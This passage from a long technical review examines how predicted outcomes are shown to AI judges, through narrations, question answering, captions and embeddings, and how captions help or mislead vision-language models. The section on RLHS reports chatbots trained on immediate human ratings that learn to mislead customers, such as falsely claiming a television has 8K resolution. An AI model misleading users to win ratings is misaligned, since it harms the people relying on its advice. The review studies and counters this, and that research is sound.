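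The robot is mathematically guaranteed to keep every correct option in at least 85% of scenarios, averaged over scenarios like those used for calibration. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes correct and complete narrations and accurate predictions from the world model, and they suggest including the uncertainty of both in future work. If the narrations misreported an outcome in 18% of scenarios, the guaranteed share in which the robot kept every correct option and had true narrations would fall from 85% to 67%. All the judges in the experiment read narrations, so it cannot show whether a judge without them would have done better.

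### Later robots

The laboratory behind FOREWARN has also built robots that use words mainly to state the goal. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot model writes its own plan, such as picking up a can of soup. A simulator predicts the outcome of each candidate action, and a vision-language model scores how well that outcome matches the plan. This approach improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways.

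In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) scored predicted touch signals directly against phrases such as "grasp lightly". With predicted signals, the touch score ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 82% of the time. This method resembles the control missing from the FOREWARN study, but Wu, Si and colleagues did not compare it with narration.

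*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), from a different group, describes another way to check candidate actions before a robot moves. A vision-language model marks the gripper's intended path on the first camera image, and the robot chooses the candidate that stays closest to it. The method uses no narrations, so it doesn't replicate FOREWARN. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between narrated and unnarrated judging, so the evidence from that comparison is limited to three tasks in one laboratory.

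## Other ways of presenting a predicted outcome to a judge

FOREWARN predicts an outcome as latent states and then translates them into a sentence. Other systems predict directly in sentences, answer particular questions about the future, or check short claims against imagined pictures. One compares the prediction with the instruction without producing any text. None of the groups tested their system against FOREWARN, but several compared two ways of presenting a predicted outcome, which helps show where words are useful.

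### Predicting the future in words

Agents that browse the web were among the first to judge predicted text. Two systems from 2024, WebDreamer and Web Agents with World Models, predict the result of each possible click and choose the click with the best one. WebDreamer prompts an existing language model for the predictions, while Web Agents with World Models trains a model to make them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes both as pioneers of planning with simulated web pages. Li and colleagues distinguish two uses of such predictions. An agent can simulate several actions and choose among them, or it can pick one action first and use the prediction to screen or rewrite it.

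*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from web pages, which are already mostly text, to physical tasks such as cooking. The model takes the start of a video and generates text describing the goal, what the finished state should look like, and a list of actions, each followed by what it changes. For example, after "preheat the skillet", the text says that the skillet goes from cold to hot. The researchers chose text over generated video because video takes a lot of computation to produce and includes many details that don't matter to the task.

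In this design the model predicts the outcome directly in text, so no later step can mistranslate the prediction. But the researchers still translate video into text when they prepare the training data. A captioning model described segments of 180,000 videos, and a language model turned the captions into plans without seeing the videos. In one collection of first-person recordings, captioning reduced 1.1 terabytes of video to less than 900 megabytes of text. If the captions never mention where the fingers touch a cup, the model trained on them has little chance of learning to predict it.

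The judge, a small language model called a critic, reads the goal and a plan with its predicted changes, then scores the plan, with lower scores for better plans. The researchers trained it without human labels. They took part of a real plan and added either its true next step, which should lower the score, or a step from an unrelated task, which should raise it. They also shuffled the steps, which should raise the score too. These examples teach the critic to recognise a plan that makes sense for its goal. They don't include plausible steps that would fail physically, so the critic may not penalise a prediction that a skillet will heat up on a stove that is off.

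The system writes several plans and picks the one its critic rates best. Five people compared pairs of plans from different systems, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Picking the best-rated of 20 plans scored 1261, compared with 992 for another version of the system. That gap of 269 points corresponds to winning about 82% of direct comparisons. The paper instead reports a 27% improvement over writing a single plan, but this percentage means little because Elo scores start from an arbitrary number. It is also unclear what the weaker version did, because the results table labels it as the single-plan version while the text describes it as choosing the plan rated worst. If the text is right, the comparison is between the critic's best-rated and worst-rated plans, which would exaggerate the benefit of using a critic.

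Another experiment tested more directly whether describing outcomes helps the critic. The researchers gave it a complete plan followed by irrelevant steps and checked whether it assigned the lowest cost to the point where the goal had been achieved. It did so 96.9% of the time when it read actions and their consequences, and 88.1% when it read only the actions. On first-person kitchen recordings, which the critic had not seen in training, leaving out the consequences reduced accuracy much more, from 90.1% to 64.0%.

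Stating the consequences therefore helped this critic, though a more capable model might have inferred them from the actions. The measured benefit is probably too large, for two reasons. The critic had trained mostly on plans that included consequences, so removing them also made its input unfamiliar. In addition, the consequences came from captions of what happened in the videos, so they were more reliable than predictions would be.

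*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested text descriptions and pictures of predicted screens with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents already had tutorials for their tasks. Text predictions did not improve their results, so the researchers gave the judge the real future screens, which no world model could improve on. These also helped little. The researchers analysed 2,116 failed attempts and attributed most of them to the judge's reasoning about future states. Most often, the judge failed to recognise whether a screen showed the task completed. A better picture or a more complete description would not help such a judge much.

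### Answering set questions about the future

When a model describes an outcome freely, its description may include some details and omit others. The model in *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead answers a given question about the outcome, such as whether the gripper will be touching the block. It receives the question along with the current camera image and a planned series of movements, and answers without producing a picture of the future.

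To choose among plans, a person or another model first turns the task into questions, each with a desired answer and a weight for its importance. The value of a plan is

V = Σ weight × P(desired answer | image, plan, question)

where the sum runs over the questions. In the cup example, a designer might ask whether the gripper will hold the handle, with "yes" as the desired answer and a weight of 1, and whether the fingers will be inside the cup, with "no" as the desired answer and a weight of 2. If the model gives a plan a 90% chance of the first answer and a 95% chance of the second, the plan's value is 0.9 + 1.9 = 2.8. A rim grasp with chances of 20% and 30% gets 0.8. When someone mentions oil on the handle, the designer can reverse the first desired answer and drop the second question, and the rim grasp then wins by 0.8 to 0.1.

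These probabilities also preserve uncertainty. A narrating model that assigns a 60% probability to a handle grasp will usually just write "handle", so the judge can't tell how uncertain the prediction was. The weighted sum takes the 60% into account.

The researchers tested the model in two simulated settings in which a robot arm reaches for, pushes, separates or stacks blocks. They used it to adjust the movements that an ordinary policy proposed. The average success rate rose from 14.4% to 81.6% in one setting and from 45.3% to 76.0% in the other.

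They also built a version that generates a picture of the future and then asks the same question-answering model about the picture. On four two-move tasks, this version succeeded 4% of the time on average, the same as the policy alone, compared with 56% when the model answered directly, without a picture. In scenes with unfamiliar colours or backgrounds, average success rates were 50% with pictures, 55% for the policy alone and 77% with direct answers. Generating pictures therefore didn't help on these tasks, and sometimes lowered success. Some of the difference may come from the search method, because the picture version sampled many plans at random and kept the better ones, while the direct version calculated how to adjust each plan.

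The direct answers were right 93% of the time in one setting and 97% in the other, but only 88% in both when the scenes were unfamiliar. These figures are higher than FOREWARN's 82% for narrations, but the tasks differ, and a yes-or-no question is easier to get right than a sentence. The main practical obstacle is getting training data, because the researchers generated the questions and answers automatically from the simulator's exact record of where every object was, and real kitchens have no such record. The plan's value also doesn't reflect anything the questions leave out.

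### Checking claims against imagined views

A third design keeps the pictures and uses words to decide which ones to look at. It builds on MindJourney, a 2025 system that answers spatial questions about a photograph, such as which way the camera turned. A world model generates the views a person would see after stepping forward or turning. A vision-language model scores how helpful each view is, and the best-scoring views go to the model that answers the question.

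Jha, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, tested the quality of MindJourney's scores by replacing the scoring model with random selection. On a sample of 50 questions, the answering model was less uncertain with the random views than with the selected ones. The scoring model was also biased toward left turns, which made up about half of its selections.

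In their alternative, ViSA, a model compares each imagined view with the original photograph and writes two to four short claims about what changed, such as that a chair has appeared at the left edge. In a separate step, a model checks each claim against the same pictures, marks it as supported, contradicted or undecided, and assigns a confidence score. A view's score is the share of supported claims multiplied by the average confidence. If three of four claims are supported and the average confidence is 0.8, the view scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

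The researchers tested the methods on two sets of questions. SAT-Real has 150 questions about real photographs, many with only two possible answers. The selection from MMSI-Bench has 162 harder, four-option questions that often depend on fine details. The averages below cover searches one and two steps deep and different numbers of selected views.

| How the views were selected | SAT-Real, one step | SAT-Real, two steps | MMSI-Bench, one step | MMSI-Bench, two steps |
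|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imagined views | 41% | 41% | 27% | 27% |
| At random | 64% | 62% | 32% | 30% |
| MindJourney's score | 65% | 67% | 30% | 33% |
| ViSA's checked claims | 69% | 68% | 31% | 30% |

On SAT-Real, nearly all of the improvement came from simply having imagined views. Checking claims added four or five points to MindJourney's result in one-step searches and about one point in two-step searches. Each score has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, so only the benefit of having the views is well established. On MMSI-Bench, no method of selecting views was consistently better than choosing them at random. With two views and a one-step search, ViSA scored 25.9%, slightly below the model that saw no imagined views.

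Jha and colleagues attribute the failure to the world model. Questions on MMSI-Bench can depend on texture or exact alignment, and the imagined views lacked this detail. As evidence, they report that an automatic rating of picture quality was lower for MMSI-Bench views (4.5) than for SAT-Real views (5.1). But the rating predicts how attractive people would find a picture, which is only a rough guide to whether its geometry is right.

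Another limit of ViSA is that it checks each claim against the imagined view, with no access to the real scene from that angle. Better pictures would reduce this problem but not remove it. In an example from *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026), the world model generates a new view of a room but leaves out a white table that the question depends on. A claim that the table has disappeared from view would be true of the picture, so ViSA would count it as supported.

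### Comparing futures and goals without words

The last of the four designs puts the instruction into words, but not the outcome. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing embedding model, which converts both videos and sentences into lists of numbers. The embedding model was built to find videos that match a text search, so it gives similar lists to a clip of a hand lifting a cup and the sentence "lift the cup".

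The system represents each planned robot movement as a short series of drawn pictures of the arm. A trained predictor uses these pictures and the current camera image to estimate how the embedding model would encode a video of the result. The embedding model reduces that estimate to a single list of numbers and does the same for the instruction. The robot carries out the plan whose list is closest to the instruction's list. Only the predictor needs training, and it learns from recordings of robot movements without written labels.

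The researchers tested the system in simulation on 288 tasks with new instructions and new printed images, such as putting a particular cube on a picture of a particular animal. Every task could be solved with a movement from the training demonstrations, so the test mainly measured whether the system chose the right one. The Grounded World Model succeeded in 87% of the tasks. Ten policies that convert pictures and instructions directly into movements averaged 22%, although they had succeeded in 90% of the training tasks. When the researchers replaced the predictions with encodings of what would really happen, success rose only to 93%. When a different world model generated video and the embedding model encoded it, success was 17%.

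On a physical robot arm in two new scenes, the Grounded World Model completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks, while a system that uses a large vision-language model to interpret instructions completed 52. The Grounded World Model handled indirect instructions, such as placing an object in the container made of paper, without describing any outcome in words.

This is close to the control missing from the FOREWARN study, a judge that compares latent states with an instruction it has never seen. Its success makes it harder to argue that a system needs to describe outcomes in words to handle new goals. But these instructions mostly changed which object to move and where to put it. None resembled the oily-handle instruction, where the object stays the same and the judge has to infer that a different grasp is now better. A search model may place "serve the cup, whose handle is oily" close to any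 video of a cup being served, however the gripper holds it.

The result also depends heavily on the embedding model. With a smaller model from the same family, even encodings of the true futures led to success only 33% of the time, and with a different video encoder they never did.

The four designs also differ in what someone has to do when the goal changes and in what a person can inspect afterwards.

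| System | What the judge receives | What a new goal requires | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Language World Model | Actions and written consequences | A new written goal, and usually new plans | The plan and its predicted effects |
| Semantic World Models | Probabilities of answers | New questions, desired answers or weights | Each question and its answer |
| ViSA | Imagined views, selected by checking claims | New claims about the views | The claims and the views |
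| Grounded World Model | Lists of numbers for the future and the goal | A new instruction | A similarity score |

If the Grounded World Model chooses the wrong grasp, an engineer can't tell from its score whether the prediction or the comparison was wrong. In the real-robot trials, the researchers could identify two mistaken choices of object only by watching the arm. With Semantic World Models, an engineer could at least see which answer was wrong.

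### Agents that misuse correct predictions

All of these systems give the judge predictions automatically. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to consult a simulator. They tested nine vision-language models on four interactive tasks, including crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and pushing boxes into place. For these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct. The models also answered four sets of spatial questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator.

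Many models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 used it in 21% of the interactive tasks and never for the picture questions, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all the interactive tasks. The agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Some kept replanning without making progress, and others misread the prediction or ignored it and stuck with their first idea.

Access to correct predictions made most models worse at the interactive tasks. Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for the rest. The paper describes the loss as up to 5%, but its results include larger losses. Llama 4 Maverick's average success on the interactive tasks fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%, with most of the benefit on the frozen lake, where its success rose from 77% to 89%. Requiring every agent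 to simulate before acting lowered average success on every task.

Qian and colleagues suggest that agents go wrong partly because they use the simulator to confirm one guess. They recommend simulating several possibilities and choosing among them, as FOREWARN does with its six plans. The harm they found may therefore be smaller in systems with a fixed procedure for comparing plans. The study of computer-use agents shows that the problem doesn't disappear, because its judge also reasoned poorly about accurate predictions.

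In one additional experiment, the researchers replaced the simulator's pictures with descriptions written by another model and tested two agents again.

| Agent | Frozen lake, pictures | Frozen lake, descriptions | Spatial questions, pictures | Spatial questions, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 47% | 54% | 51% |

These results are only weak evidence that words are enough for a simple grid but lose the geometry that spatial questions depend on. Judging by the published usage rates, the frozen lake test had 64 games, so each improvement is about one game. The losses on spatial questions are harder to explain, because in the main experiment GPT-5 never consulted the simulator on those questions and Qwen did so less than 1% of the time. Changing the simulator's output can't affect an agent that doesn't use it, so either the agents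 consulted it much more often when it returned text, or something else about the new set-up lowered their scores.

The same problem affects the finding that a better video generator made no difference to GPT-5 and its smaller version. Both models had used the original generator on at most 1% of the picture questions, so improving it could hardly have helped.

A cleaner comparison would show a judge the same predicted outcome in several forms and keep everything else fixed. *Representing the Unseen* (2026) introduces a set of spatial questions designed for this. A simulator supplies several correct representations of the same hidden scene, so that any difference in the answers comes from how the scene is presented.

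### Deciding when to trust a prediction

The agents' reluctance would be sensible if the simulator were often wrong. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models Meet Language Models* that generated futures vary between attempts and can look plausible while being wrong for the task. A judge that treats every prediction as fact will sometimes do worse than one without predictions.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose surroundings are described entirely in text. The same agent received no prediction, an unreliable prediction or a perfect one. It chose actions less accurately with unreliable predictions than with none, and more accurately with perfect ones. Perfect predictions helped more here than in the experiments with screens, perhaps because they were in text, like everything else the agent observed.

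Their system, WorldEvolver, withholds predictions that it considers unreliable. It takes the probability that the world model gave to each word or word fragment as it wrote the prediction, and calculates the geometric mean:

q = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of fragments and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th fragment. If q is below a chosen threshold, the agent decides without the prediction.

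This average can hide doubt about the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes a 20-word prediction about the cup and assigns 99% probability to every word except "handle", which gets 50%, the same as "rim". The geometric mean is still about 0.96, so the prediction would pass most thresholds. Asking separately about the grasp, as in Semantic World Models, would reveal the uncertainty.

Other researchers have tried to avoid unnecessary predictions. The system in *When and How Much to Imagine* first checks whether the existing picture is enough to answer the question, and generates new views only if it is not. *Thinking with Imagination* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to train a model to call the simulator only when imagined views lead to a better answer than answering without them.

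A robot can also test its predictions as it moves. In *When to Trust Imagination* (2026), the robot compares the images it predicted with what its camera then sees, and stops following the plan when they no longer match. It can therefore make long uninterrupted movements when events are predictable and check more often when they are not. But it can discover a mistake only after it has started moving, which is too late if the gripper's fingers are already in the guest's water.

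### Showing people the consequences before they rate an answer

Predicted outcomes can also help people judge what an AI system says. Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. The raters usually judge an answer as soon as they read it. If a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may be very satisfied with the answer until the television arrives.

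Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such ratings depend on the rater's own forecast of what will happen, which the chatbot's answer can distort. Training then rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic. Their method simulates a customer acting on the advice, uses a world model to predict the result, and shows that result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation can be imperfect, because the world model's mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to mislead anyone as long as the world model works independently of the chatbot's answer. But if the world model treated the false claim about the television as true, its prediction would repeat the claim.

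The researchers trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, acted as the customer, the world model and the evaluator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. During training with immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but the real value of the advice fell, while both rose during training with simulated consequences.

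They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they could not see. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the product. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement; otherwise, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

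| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart by their first impressions. Telling them whether the product met the requirement lowered the first chatbot's average rating by more than a point. A short statement of an outcome can evidently correct a judgement when the only other information comes from the system being judged.

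Participants in the experiment learned the true outcome, and only the AI evaluator used simulated outcomes, during training, so the experiment doesn't show that simulated outcomes improve people's judgement. The study also covered just ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance. The outcomes were easy to state because a product either had the feature or did not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of advice that unfolds over many stages. The consequences of advice about a career or a medical treatment are harder to predict and to describe in a sentence, and an evaluator who trusted a wrong prediction could reward bad advice.

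## Judging from a caption instead of the image

Image captioning most clearly shows what a description loses, because the image is still available for comparison. Researchers can ask a model the same question with the image, with a caption instead (a text bottleneck), and with both (a text supplement). The image is usually a photograph or a screenshot, so the results measure the effect of describing it without any errors from a world model.

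People also lose information when they rely on a caption. In an experiment in *VQA* (2015), people who read a human-written caption answered questions about the image significantly less accurately than people who saw it.

### What captions leave out

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 vision-language models on 657 images, with about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. Each model wrote captions for the images, and a separate language model answered the questions from the captions alone. Some of the vision-language models also answered the same questions directly from the images. The table shows how many points lower the scores were with captions than with images.

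| Kind of image | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping pages | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 25.0 |
| Documents | 6.7 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 28.7 |
| Everyday photographs | 11.3 | 12.0 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| Robot and first-person scenes | 13.8 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 41.8 |

The losses for GPT-5 and Gemini are probably overstated. A question entered the test automatically only if both models had answered it correctly from the image, and people reviewed the rest. GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% with images is therefore partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better captions.

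Scores from captions varied with the type of question. These are averages across the models:

| Type of question | Score from captions | Caption judged insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs: the scene as a whole | 82% | 15% |
| Everyday photographs: which objects are present | 78% | 4% |
| Everyday photographs: colour, size and other attributes | 69% | 33% |
| Everyday photographs: spatial relations | 63% | 31% |
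| Robot scenes: the activity or task | 83% | 18% |
| Robot scenes: objects, their positions and contact | 65% | 37% |

Some of these differences may be due to harder questions. But the last row includes information needed to judge a grasp, such as what is touching what.

Lengthening the captions from about 21 words to 317 raised scores by 34 points on average, but lengthening them further to 471 words added less than half a point. With the shortest captions, the answering model lacked the information it needed for 74% of the questions in the last row. FOREWARN's narrations are also short, although it was trained on which details to mention.

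Giving the models a list of topics to cover lowered most scores compared with asking for a long caption, by 11 points on average. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form and gave less information. Designers who want narrations to follow a fixed set of questions risk the same problem. The drop can be small for a strong model, though. On robot scenes, GPT-5 scored 85.1% with the list and 86.8% when asked to describe the image in detail.

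Kim and colleagues give examples of captions that omit or misdescribe details needed to answer a question. One question about a screenshot depended on a small loading spinner beside the mouse cursor. GPT-4o-mini's caption omitted the spinner, and Qwen3-VL-4B's called it a gear icon. Another question was about a photograph of a whiteboard, and the answer was that someone had crossed out some dates. Qwen's caption mentioned the dates but not that they were crossed out.

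### When the caption does better

Sometimes a model answers better from a caption than from the image. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine sets of questions. It replaced each image with a caption written by InternVL3-14B. In control conditions, the models received no image, a blank one or random noise. The caption worked at least as well as the image in about a third of the 72 combinations of model and question set.

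On MMMU, a set that includes questions about accounting tables, captions did slightly better than images on average. The published ratios imply these accuracies for five of the models:

| Model | Image | Caption | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 49% | 58% | 50% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| InternVL3-14B | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58% | 55% | 46% |

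Many of these questions hardly test vision, since scores are high without an image. Still, compared with no image, the caption raised InternVL3.5-30B's accuracy by nearly 10 points, while the image itself lowered it slightly. This pattern is expected when a caption makes information easier for a limited judge to use. InternVL3-14B, which wrote the captions, did better with the images.

A stronger example is SPARKLE-Basic, which asks about distances between labelled points. Models averaged 57% with the images and 21% without them, so they needed the visual information, yet they did slightly better with captions than with images. Part of the benefit may have come from the model that wrote the captions, which was larger than several of the models that read them. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) also found that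 good captions can support difficult reasoning. A text-only model answered more than 75% of the questions correctly when models with 32 or 72 billion parameters wrote the captions.

Captions were a poor substitute for images on CLEVR, which uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. In one example, a small yellow cube was partly hidden. A model that saw the image correctly called it a cube. The caption described the object as hard to identify but apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and the model that read it answered "a cylinder" without mentioning any uncertainty.

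### A caption beside the image

Adding a caption can make a judge considerably less accurate even when it still sees the image. In *GEASS* (2026), Li and Zhang had models describe images in detail and then answer questions using both the image and their own description. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, adding the caption lowered the accuracy of a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 61.2% to 51.3% and that of InternVL3-8B from 66.7% to 59.9%.

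To find out which questions were answered less accurately from a caption, they paired two questions about each of 425 photographs. One was about the whole scene, such as whether people were skateboarding on a ramp, and the other was about a small object away from the centre, such as a tower in the background. Both questions used the same image and caption, so differences in accuracy could not come from the picture or the quality of its caption.

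| Input, average of four models | Whole-scene questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 65.4% | 70.8% |
| Image and own caption | 70.1% | 63.2% |
| Image and caption, using GEASS | 69.9% | 71.2% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points on both whole-scene and detail questions when the caption mentioned the subject of the question. When the caption left it out, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on whole-scene questions and by 10 to 15 on detail questions. The captions covered most of the whole-scene questions but missed about three-quarters of the details. A caption's omission can therefore mislead a judge even when the missing detail is visible in the picture.

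The real caption lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on details by almost 10 points, while filler text, an unrelated caption and a scrambled caption of the same length each lowered it by less than 3, so the extra length was not the main cause of the drop. Li and Zhang found evidence that the caption draws the models' attention away from the image. When they reduced the weight given to the caption, the models recovered much of their accuracy on details.

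### How GEASS decides when to trust a caption

GEASS runs the model once without the caption and once with it, then combines the results. Its first measure is c, the probability of the model's preferred answer without the caption. The models were usually less sure about whole scenes than about details, so a low c is a sign that the caption may help. The second measure, r, is the fraction by which the caption reduces the uncertainty (entropy) of the answer. The third, d, is 1 if the caption changes the preferred answer and 0 if it doesn't. With the published settings, the weight given to the caption is

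weight = σ(−10(c − 0.5)) × σ(5r − 2dc)

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor is small when the model was already confident. The second increases when the caption makes the answer more certain, but it has a penalty for changing the answer, which grows with the model's original confidence. GEASS starts from the scores the model gave each answer without the caption and moves them towards the scores with the caption by this weight. It does so before converting the scores into probabilities.

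Suppose a judge looking at a picture of a predicted grasp gives "handle" a 60% probability and "rim" 40%. With a caption, it gives "rim" 90%. Here c is 0.6 and r is 0.52, so the weight is about 0.22. The combined probability of "handle" falls to 46%, and the judge switches to "rim". If the judge had first given "handle" 90%, the weight would have been about 0.003 and the answer would have stayed the same.

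GEASS raised the Qwen model's HallusionBench accuracy to 64.8% and InternVL3-8B's to 68.9%, both better than with the image alone. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, it improved on the image alone by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The method needs no training but takes about 2.3 times as much computation as answering normally. The published settings were the best of those tried on these same benchmarks, so the gains may be slightly smaller elsewhere.

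The method measures how much a caption changes the model's certainty, not whether the caption is true. In the grasp example, the judge would switch to "rim" even if the caption were wrong. Li and Zhang acknowledge that they assume captions omit things far more often than they invent them. This assumption may not hold for robot narrations, whose errors include naming the wrong point of contact. GEASS also needs the image, so it can't help a judge that sees only narrations.

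### Details a model has but gets wrong in words

A model may describe an image wrongly because it never registered a detail, or because it registered the detail but didn't use it in its answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reading the model's internal numbers with a simple test called a probe. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu, Bonnen and colleagues did this on six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another. The models' answers were often no better than chance, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision component alone. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model's ability to interpret the visual information limits performance.

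Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested whether having a name for something makes a difference. Models had to match a marked item to one of four options in a second picture. Some items had common names, such as a bicycle pedal or a star. Others did not, such as the junction of two parts of a bicycle frame or a randomly generated squiggle. The probe chose the option whose internal representation was most similar to that of the marked item. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

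| Item to match | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 54% | 65% | 69% |
| Object parts without names | 40% | 48% | 62% |
| Familiar shapes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57% | 38% | 86% |

The gap was largest for the squiggles, where written reasoning made the answers worse. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to invented descriptions that misled the model. The probe results are slightly inflated because they come from the best-performing layer, but that is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better and relied less on names, so the weakness seems to come from training rather than from a fixed limit of the design.

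A similar gap appears in counting. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to count the black stones a model has registered on a board, then compares that count with the true number and the model's answer. If the board has 12 black stones and the probe finds 12 but the model answers 9, the whole error arose after the vision stage. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that models often represent the correct number in early layers but then give a wrong answer.

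A probe can find information that has no influence on the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that the evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers of three models but had little effect on the output until the final layers. As the researchers increasingly blurred the images, many of the models' answers stayed the same and still counted as correct. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy without retraining by highlighting the image regions that deeper layers had already identified as relevant.

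On these tasks, much of the loss happens between the internal representation and the answer, so a sharper image would not recover it. A judge trained to read the representation directly could avoid some of this loss. Narration is riskiest when the difference between two outcomes has no common name, such as a grip slightly too close to where the handle joins the cup.

A model can read an image correctly and still answer a question about it wrongly. Kim and colleagues asked a model short questions about each fact needed to answer a larger question. In 21% to 22% of cases, it got at least one fact wrong and also got the full question wrong. In another 29% to 32%, it got every fact right but still answered the full question incorrectly, so a more accurate caption might not have helped. Training an 8-billion-parameter model first to read such facts from images and then to use them raised its accuracy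 from 62% to 74% when it had the relevant evidence. The researchers used captions to prepare the training but not when the model answered, so words can improve a judge that still works from the image.

### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

Judges can also neglect an image because the text is more appealing. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave models an image, a question and two answers, and checked whether the models preferred the same answer as people. Removing the image made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another.

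The judges tended to choose the answer with more explanation or detail. In one example, the question was about a park's name, which wasn't visible in the image. One answer correctly said so, and the other gave a name and claimed it was written on a bench. The judge preferred the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, had recognised that the name wasn't visible.

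On the first benchmark, GPT-4o's choice matched people's 85% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. Guessing would have matched 50% of the time. GPT-4o also classified which answers were more informative, which may exaggerate its own bias, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B had gaps of 41 and 53 points. Length explains only part of the effect, because GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points when the two answers were about equally long.

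Adding a plain caption of the image changed the accuracy of the eight judges tested by less than two points. The researchers' correction, BIRCH, uses a more specific text. The judge first checks both answers against the image, corrects or removes unsupported claims, and merges the results into one reference answer. It then compares the original answers with this reference, which covers the details they mention. A general caption often omits those details.

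BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the first benchmark from 66.5% to 75.8%, and the other judges also improved. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o's agreement with them rose from 26% to 45%, still worse than guessing. Zou and colleagues note that a judge may leave false claims in the reference, or prefer the fuller answer even when the reference is accurate. In a speed test, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per judgement.

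A robot's judge could make the same mistake when comparing narrations. It may prefer a narration that confidently describes a secure grip on the handle to one that says only that the robot holds the cup, even if the extra details are invented. BIRCH could help a judge that also has the predicted images. If the judge has only the narrations, the designer would have to make them equally detailed first.

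## Verbal overshadowing in people and in AI models

A caption can make a model less accurate even when the model also receives the picture. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people, called verbal overshadowing, since 1990. Someone who describes a face in words may afterwards be worse at recognising it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, only some of which could apply to an AI judge.

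### The robbery film

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a short film of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then looked at a line-up of eight photographs that included the robber, and either picked someone or said the robber was not there. When participants wrote their descriptions 20 minutes after the film and just before the line-up, 39% picked the robber, compared with 64% of those who had described nothing.

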